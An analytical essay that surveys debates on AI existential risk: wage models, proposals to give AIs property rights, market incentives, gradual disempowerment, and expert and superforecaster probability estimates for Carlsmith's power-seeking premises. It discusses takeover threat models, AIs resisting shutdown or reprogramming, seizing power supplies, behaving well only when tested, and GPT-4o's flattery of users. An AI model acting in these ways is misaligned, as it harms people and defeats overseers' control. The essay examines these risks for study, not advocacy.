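Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize with Erdil and Besiroglu, worked out what might happen to wages if AIs could do every job. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model in which output is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here L is labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output that one more worker would produce.

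Suppose, for example, that the exponents are 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land (invented numbers), and that AIs multiply the supply of labor by 100. If nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 16% of what it was, because a hundred times as many workers share the same machines and land. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage still falls to about 63% of what it was, because the amount of land is fixed. Better technology could make up the difference if it raised output by about 60%.

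Barnett thinks rapid technological progress could keep wages high for many years. But technology has physical limits, and when progress slows, the shortage of land and energy will push wages down. In earlier centuries, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers who couldn't afford food died and labor became scarce again. If AIs did the work, the workforce wouldn't shrink, so wages could fall to the cost of running an AI. AIs could legally bid up the price of farmland until a human wage no longer bought enough food. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

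Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. In his model, the supply of computing power grows without limit and eventually does all the work that growth depends on. A worker is still worth the computing power it would take to replace them, so wages stay positive and on average end up higher than before, but they stop rising with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs at most 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. On those figures, 8 billion brains would provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of the world's computing power, and labor's share of income would be about as small. The two economists differ largely because only Barnett's economy eventually runs short of something essential.

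Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to leave most people vastly better off even if wages collapse, because they have other income, such as from investments. Barnett also mentions government welfare and charity. This optimism is coherent, but it has little to do with comparative advantage. People who live on dividends are safe as long as those with the power to take their shares choose not to, and people who own nothing depend on the generosity of others.

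### Giving AIs something to lose

If human safety depends on AIs respecting property, one way to encourage that respect is to let AIs own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes misaligned AIs and people toward war by treating AIs as their owners' property. A company will want to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from the company's, the AI will want to prevent that, and neither has any reason to trust the other's promises.

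They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

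Courts could enforce small bargains, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or what they own. Corporations already have these rights. The threat of a fine might also deter an AI that had property to lose. As evidence that trade promotes peace, they cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today.

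The model is less reassuring than its totals make it seem. Even with contracts, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since that gets it 1,000 instead of nothing, so trade keeps the peace only while each side trusts the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade were needed. But if an AI values each round 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 to it, while attacking is worth 5,000. The model also assumes that an AI earns nothing after winning, although it could put the captured land and power stations to work.

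Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety research podcast AXRP, put several objections to Salib in the episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He said that wages might be too low for people to live on, and that a superintelligence might find people too much trouble to deal with, since even sweeping around its servers could require instructions that no human would understand. He also worried that if both sides foresee a time when the AIs no longer need people, humans might strike early, and the AIs, expecting this, might strike first.

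Salib granted that wages could turn out too low and the cost of dealing with people too high. He also accepted that both sides have to believe that trade might continue indefinitely. Filan suggested that people should perhaps then find out how long trade would last but not tell the AIs. Salib's better answer was that early trade could give people more time. For example, a government could grant an AI rights on condition that it accepted rules to slow further AI progress.

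How long people remain useful depends on what the AIs are short of. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't run on chips, but if it were short of energy it would do the work itself, since it would use less energy than a person. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They also discuss the worry that an AI could use its rights to gain power until it no longer had to fear people or trade with them, though they think the proposal would do more good than harm.

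Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, makes a different argument for property rights in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He thinks that AIs with their own property would come to rely on the system of ownership and would not want to undermine it by robbing people. This argument doesn't require human labor to be worth anything. It is most convincing if there are many AIs that don't trust each other, because each would have reason to fear that robbing humans would set a precedent for robbing AIs. It is less convincing if the AIs could agree on a rule that protected their own property and not ours, much as American colonists had strict laws against stealing land from one another while they took it from Native Americans.

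### Would a dangerous AI sell?

None of this would matter if companies never built an AI that cared little about people. LeCun remarked that nobody would be stupid enough to build a car without brakes. Hardly anyone would buy one, either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that businesses have little use for AI they can't control, because it would make too many costly mistakes, and that regulation can strengthen the incentive to avoid it.

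Self-driving cars are a good example for the optimists. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and dragged her about six meters while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year, while its rival Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

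Lawsuits can have a similar effect. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI responded quickly, introducing parental controls the next month, but only after the kind of harm they were meant to prevent had occurred.

Yudkowsky thinks the market selects for the wrong kind of AI. In MIRI's essay on sunlight, he imagines OpenAI building an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and never bothers anyone. OpenAI would call this a failure and build another. Customers will pay for an AI that keeps working on a hard problem until it's solved, so companies will keep making AIs more persistent. LeCun could agree but add that customers also want an AI that doesn't hurt them. However, they have less reason to pay for one that doesn't hurt strangers, just as car buyers have less reason to pay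 for cleaner exhaust than for good brakes.

Customers may prefer an AI that is bad for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the model did well in standard evaluations and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

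Public ridicule got the update withdrawn within days, as optimists can point out, but the flattery was obvious, and people posted screenshots of it. An AI that flattered its users more subtly might simply have sold better. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users missed the old model's warmth that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. The update's withdrawal is fairly good evidence that companies fix embarrassing faults quickly, but its release also shows that a company may act on good numbers despite its testers' doubts.

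Markets and courts work best on harms that are visible, happen repeatedly and are small enough for the company responsible to afford. An AI takeover might meet none of these conditions, and if it caused extinction, no one would be left to sue. Suppose that releasing an AI carries a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, and that the company is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If the release would bring in $20 billion, a company that cared only about money would go ahead.

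### Why careful companies might still hurry

The leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that development should slow down, but each company would lose business to its competitors if it slowed down alone. In September 2026, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

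The plaintiffs had a point about competition law, which exists because companies that agree to produce less usually harm their customers. Skeptics about AI risk can add that a slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead. But the dispute weakens the claim that commercial incentives are enough to protect people. If safety sold well enough, a company that slowed down to make its AI safer would gain customers, and its chief executive wouldn't need the government's permission to talk to rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger if regulators set the same rules for everyone, because then no company gains by neglecting safety, but people are then relying on governments more than on markets.

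A race also undermines the argument that an AI would lose little by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks that protecting people would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If companies or countries raced to build superintelligence and then handed the race over to their AIs, a month's delay could decide who won.

### Losing influence without a hostile AI

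Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incentives could harm people even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. A government that treats its people badly enough risks strikes, desertion and falling tax revenue. If AIs could do all of this work more cheaply, those in charge would lose a practical reason to keep people content.

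Nobody would have to plan this. A company that let AIs make its decisions would outcompete one whose managers insisted on understanding each decision. A government funded by taxes on data centers could neglect its schools without losing revenue, as some oil-rich states have neglected their citizens. Each change would make the others easier. Companies that no longer employed people could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them, and AIs that wrote most of the news could make these changes seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might eventually be unable to reverse the process, which could leave them permanently without power and perhaps without the means to live.

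Restrepo's prediction that labor's share of income will fall toward zero fits this argument, although he draws no political conclusion from it. Barnett and colleagues would accept much of the economics but still expect people to prosper. Retired people, for example, do no paid work and often live well. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live among workers who expect to retire too, and that no government has ever been able to do without workers.

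It is harder to explain why people would let this happen if their AIs were obedient. They could ask the AIs to warn them that they were losing influence and to help them get it back. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a company or country that acted on the warning and kept people in charge would fall behind its competitors. But governments already stop companies from competing in ways that voters dislike, such as employing children, and trade agreements sometimes extend such rules across borders. For this to work with AI, voters would have to demand the rules while governments still needed voters, or elections would have to keep binding governments that no longer needed voters.

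## Which premises carry the disagreement when experts put a number on each?

Two people can disagree about training, power and incentives and still give the same chance of disaster, or agree on nearly everything and give very different chances. To find which belief explains the difference, they can break the conclusion into premises that all have to be true, and estimate the chance of each one assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that every premise holds. For example, if there is a 40% chance of rain and a tent leaks in a quarter of rainstorms, there is a 10% chance that it rains and the tent leaks. The second figure has to be the chance of a leak when it rains, not on an average night.

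In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main hypotheses in the debate, with arrows showing which hypotheses support which. The diagram had no probabilities. By 2022 a group that included Cottier had expanded it into a model that accepts numerical estimates, but Carlsmith had already published a simpler chain of premises with a probability for each.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The premises are about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

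1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
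5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The chance that the first three premises are all true is 21%. Adding the premise about high-impact failures lowers it to 14%, and all the premises together give about 5%. Carlsmith called the 5% figure unstable. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without publishing new numbers for the separate premises.

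Most of the premises express assumptions that people already argue about in words. The exception is timelines, which concerns the pace of progress and not how an AI would treat anyone. Incentives is the commercial case for building agents, which Tarsney also makes. Alignment difficulty depends on what training puts into a model. It also depends on instrumental convergence, because in this argument a system with flawed aims is dangerous only if power would help it achieve them. High-impact failures depend partly on whether companies would be careful enough not to release such a system, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Disempowerment is about whether people could still stop the system.

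The catastrophe premise is the one that involves the AI's good will. Someone who expects a superintelligence to discover morality might not regard human disempowerment as a catastrophe, but Carlsmith doubts that a superintelligence would discover it.

### What the reviewers and superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers to estimate the same premises. This method, called structured elicitation, collects expert judgements by a fixed procedure so that the answers can be compared. Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, agreed to publication. Their totals ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002%, or one in five million, to Soares's at least 77%. The median was about 3%, but it is weak evidence about experts in general because the reviewers were invited.

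Open Philanthropy reports paying the company Good Judgment $231,000 for a second round of reviews. The reviewers this time were 21 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They worked alone in September 2022 and later argued on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. By May 2023, their median probability for the whole chain of premises was 1%.

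| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters working alone, middle half | Superforecasters, final median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to 90% | 35% to 90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 100% | 70% to 95% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 90% | 39% to 70% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 5% to 50% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 1% to 29% | 5% |
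| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 100% | 20% to 98% | 40% |

The reviewers' column leaves out an anonymous computer scientist whose answers were partly missing or ambiguous. Only Thorstad gave very low figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Without his answers, the lowest figures for those premises are 15% and 20% respectively, and the ratio between the highest and lowest answers is largest for timelines and high-impact failures.

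The superforecasters disagreed most about disempowerment. Anyone in the top quarter thought it at least 29 times as likely as anyone in the bottom quarter did. For alignment difficulty, the corresponding ratio was less than two.

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would have strong reasons to build APS systems and great trouble making them safe, but far less likely that this would end in catastrophe. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Carlsmith said that the result had made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view, but that the written arguments hadn't moved him much. He was particularly reluctant to defer on the catastrophe premise, which he considers largely a question of ethics.

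Much of the argument over disempowerment is about warning shots, failures big enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave disempowerment 20%, thought misbehaving systems would be relatively easy to correct unless one AI's abilities grew explosively or many AIs coordinated to deceive people for a long time. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, expects few warning shots, because he thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any they get. He points out that Covid cost about $10 trillion and governments still haven't banned risky research on viruses. Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, did change how people behaved.

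### Dividing the gap between two reviewers

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, multiplied his estimates for the premises and got 30%. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, got 0.4%. Lifland's result is about 74 times Garfinkel's.

That ratio is the product of six smaller ratios, one for each premise. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of 74 is the sum of the logarithms of the six ratios. Each premise's share of that sum is its share of the gap.

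| Premise | Lifland | Garfinkel | Ratio | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 2.17 | 0.34 | 18% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.00 | 0.70 | 37% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.80 | 0.26 | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 0.43 | 23% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 0.10 | 5% |
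| All six | 30% | 0.4% | 74 | 1.87 | 100% |

Alignment difficulty accounts for the largest part of the disagreement. Garfinkel thought that developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and he was skeptical of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith stated it. Yet if he adopted Lifland's 75% for this premise and changed nothing else, his overall estimate would rise only to 2%. Agreeing on any single premise would not bring the two men's overall estimates together.

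Other pairs of experts disagree most about different premises. Lifland's total is between eight and nine times Tarsney's 3.5%, and high-impact failures account for the largest share of that gap, 38%. Alignment difficulty accounts for nearly half of the gap between Lifland and Thorstad, the critic of instrumental convergence.

People with almost the same total may disagree about the premises. Aschenbrenner reached 0.5%, close to Garfinkel's total, but he thought alignment difficulty was nearly three times as likely. His lower odds on disempowerment and catastrophe offset this difference. He gave those lower odds partly because he thought an uncorrected AI's values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours.

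Because the shares measure ratios, the difference between 0.1% and 1% counts as much as the difference between 10% and 100%. A very small number therefore dominates the calculation, even if the person who gave it meant little more than "I doubt it".

Most of these estimates date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone who now regards timelines and incentives as settled can set both to 100% and keep the other estimates the same. Carlsmith's original total then rises to 10%, Lifland's to 51% and Garfinkel's to 1.7%, and the ratio between Lifland and Garfinkel falls from 74 to 30. But the other estimates may also need to change. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AI of this kind arrived after 2070, presumably because people would have longer to prepare.

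### Does multiplying make disaster look unlikely?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each about a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning at 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He says people don't adjust the later probabilities enough when they assume the earlier stages have happened, overlook other routes to the same result, and prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely.

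Forecasters who fail to update can badly underestimate a risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are three safeguards against a dangerous AI, and alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each safeguard fails 90% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Each therefore has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The true chance that all three fail is 36.5%, because they tend to fail together when alignment is hard. Multiplication gives the right answer if the forecaster updates properly after each failure. Once one safeguard has failed, alignment is probably hard, so the second has an 82% chance of failing. If that fails too, the third has an 89% chance. Few people can reliably make these adjustments in their heads.

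Soares suspects that something like this explains Carlsmith's total. A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near 50%, which produces a total of 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares tried both versions and got 77% with three premises but 69% with six, although his opinion of the danger hadn't changed.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. He also wrote the argument with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledged that this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. In his replies to Soares, he gave the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while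 a shark eats them. Anyone judging that prediction should break it into parts.

Soares answered that survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. In his illustration, people need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three, for instance if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. This seems the better way to argue, because the two can now discuss what disaster and safety each require, a question the arithmetic can't settle.

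The same dispute arose again after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways people might escape disaster: nobody builds a superintelligence (10%), ordinary training makes it safe (70%), better methods do (70%), a near miss leads people to shut it down (60%), or it proves unable to defeat humanity (20%). The chance that all five fail is 2.6%, which he considers alarmingly high. He says he estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier ways had failed, and that people who forget to multiply make the opposite mistake. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replies that Bentham's Bulldog still didn't adjust his estimates enough for those earlier failures. Harms also shows that the method can exaggerate danger. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable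 for a year like 2093, the estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction.

### Routes that the premises leave out

Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound because an AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He deliberately left out disasters in which AI gives the wrong people power. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe also hardly fits his premises, because it doesn't require any AI to seek power.

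Some people's overall estimates are much higher than the product of their estimates for the premises. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to 44%, but he put the overall chance at 65%. One superforecaster's multiply to 0.007%, but that person's overall estimate was 5%, about 700 times as high. Either these people have in mind other routes to the outcome, or their numbers are inconsistent. In both cases, their answers to the premises don't explain their overall forecasts, so attributing two people's disagreement to particular premises may miss its source.

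### What a premise can hide

People can give a premise the same number but interpret the premise differently. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, for two meanings of "strategically aware". Soares substituted his own idea of a dangerous AI for Carlsmith's. The superforecasters' answers on the catastrophe premise ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to civilization, so a low answer doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster expects people to fare well.

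The wording of the alignment difficulty premise matters most for AI's attitude toward humans. Under this premise, a system is safe if it wouldn't seek power in any situation it actually meets. An AI that cares about people meets this standard, but so does one that would take over if it could and never gets the chance because its makers limit its abilities and watch it closely. An optimist who gives this premise a 15% probability could therefore trust either the AI's motives or the limits and monitoring.

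*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) sets Carlsmith's premises beside its own list of claims, which separates the claim that capable systems will develop misaligned goals from the claim that they will seek power to achieve them. It also lists, as a precondition, that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which matters to anyone who fears that a model will behave well only when tested. Separate estimates can show why two experts who both arrive at 8% still disagree. One might give 80% to misaligned goals but 10% to power-seeking because they doubt instrumental convergence, while the other gives 10% and 80% because they trust training.

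## What happened when opposed forecasters spent eight weeks looking for their cruxes?

Two people's estimates for separate premises can show where they differ, but not what evidence would lead them to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has twice had forecasters who disagree about AI discuss it at length to see whether their views would converge.

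The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion.

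The blogger Scott Alexander suspected this was because many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and a few months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people with opposed views work together to find or test what divides them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024 and in a *Risk Analysis* article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

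### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned side, Rosenberg and colleagues wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

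Open Philanthropy's staff were well placed to find people who could argue the case for danger well, but the people they knew may share assumptions that other worried experts don't. Each side also had only 11 people, all chosen because they disagreed, so the medians can't show what experts in general think.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The skeptics read background essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Each summarized the other's view, and then they looked for cruxes. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative.

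The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined that as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's annual output below $1 trillion or its population below one million for at least a million years. A takeover that left most people alive but powerless would not count. Someone who thought a takeover was 60% likely, and agreed with Greenblatt that a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, might therefore answer only 15%. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project because they had come to see a takeover as more likely than a catastrophe as defined here.

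| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of the small convergence in the medians came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to talk about regulation. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group didn't clearly move in either direction.

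### Had they misunderstood each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible explanations for the disagreement:

1. The two sides had not engaged enough, or didn't understand each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things in the longer run.
4. They saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

There was moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from the two sides misunderstanding each other. In a survey at the end, both sides listed the best arguments for each position, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Skeptics knew that the other side expected alignment to be hard and companies to be careless. The skeptics also listed the need to prepare for the worst, even if it is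 unlikely, as an argument for concern, though the concerned participants stressed it much less.

A good summary doesn't prove deep understanding, and some participants complained that the other side had misread them or got facts wrong. Still, seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, and only four people in all were dissatisfied. It seems unlikely that a few more weeks of explanation would have closed a gap of 20 percentage points.

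### How much is a crux worth?

To find out whether expectations for the next few years explained the gap, participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and developed four for forecasts of about an hour. All but one concerned events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's forecasts implied if the event didn't happen.

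A crux is worth little to someone who is nearly certain how it will turn out, even if the opposite result would astonish them. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured a question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast:

VOI = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

Here p is the person's present forecast of catastrophe, c is the chance they give the event, and p₁ and p₀ are their forecasts if it does and doesn't happen. D measures how far a new forecast q is from an old one p:

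D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms are base 10, and D is zero if the forecast stays the same. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The formula helps, but it still counts the first rise only about a ninth as much as the second.

In one of their examples, a concerned person at 25% finds an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast rises to 29.7%. D is 0.0536 for the fall and 0.0025 for the rise, so the value of information is

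0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give her 0.244 on the same scale, so the crux is worth about 5% as much.

In another of the paper's examples, a skeptic at 1% considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. He would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't, which makes the question worth about 9.5% as much to him as the oracle. The examples match the median values of the participants' most informative questions, which were 5.3% of the maximum for concerned participants and 9.5% for skeptics.

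At the other extreme, the answer to a question may not change a forecast at all. In the study's public data, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a skeptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance to a wave of deadly and expensive AI cyberattacks by 2030. She put the chance of catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attacks happened.

### Why an informative question may not narrow the gap

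A question may teach both people something without bringing them closer. Suppose that the concerned person and the skeptic in those examples had the same event in mind.

| | Concerned person | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If the event happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.8 points |
| If it doesn't (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.3 points |
| Average, weighted by chance | 25% | 1% | 24 points |

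The opposed forecasters would almost agree if the event happened, but it probably won't, and they would then be further apart than before. Averaged over both outcomes, the gap between them stays at 24 points.

That follows from how consistent forecasts work. If the concerned person expected to be at 20% after learning the answer, she should be at 20% already. Each person's present forecast is the average of their possible later ones, weighted by how likely they think each is. When both give the event the same chance, neither forecast changes on average, so the expected gap can't shrink. It can grow if one of the answers would leave the skeptic more worried than the concerned person.

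For a crux to narrow the expected gap, the two people must disagree about how likely the event is. Rosenberg and colleagues give an extreme case in which Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. But Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance, and Bob gives it 44%. They agree on how an explosion would affect the risk and disagree only about how likely it is, which is the kind of disagreement the double crux method tells people to look for. By 2030, one of them would have to adopt a view close to the other's.

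Value of discrimination measures how much of a disagreement a question should remove:

VOD = G − [w × G₁ + (1 − w) × G₀]

G is the distance between the two people's current forecasts, a and b, summed in both directions as D(a, b) + D(b, a). G₁ is the distance between their forecasts after the event happens, G₀ is the distance if it doesn't happen, and w is a compromise between the probabilities they assign to the event. A positive result means they should expect their forecasts to move closer together, and a negative result means they should expect them to move further apart.

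The best crux the project found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting the ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The runner-up was best for only seven.

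When pairs were ranked by the share of their disagreement that the crux would remove, the median pair were a skeptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Yael | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, forecast now | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Forecast if it does | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

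To get w, Rosenberg and colleagues convert the two chances of the METR finding into odds, multiply them and take the square root, which gives a chance of 22.2%. By that figure, good news is likelier than Yael believes, so her average forecast drops to about 21.9%. Blake's hardly changes. The logarithmic formula gives a 5.35% reduction in their disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues apply to the original gap of 22.7 points to get 21.48. Averaging the possible gaps in percentage points instead gives about 21.7. The best crux from eight weeks' work therefore narrows the gap between this pair by about one point.

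Even that small gain depends mostly on METR finding nothing. The median skeptic gave a positive finding only a 1% chance, against 25% for the median concerned participant. If 2030 passes without one, the concerned group's median risk forecast falls from 25% to 22.8%, while the skeptics' stays near zero.

### What would change each side's mind

For both groups, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming much more worried. Concerned participants would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates of the risk, but the median skeptic would learn nothing from that.

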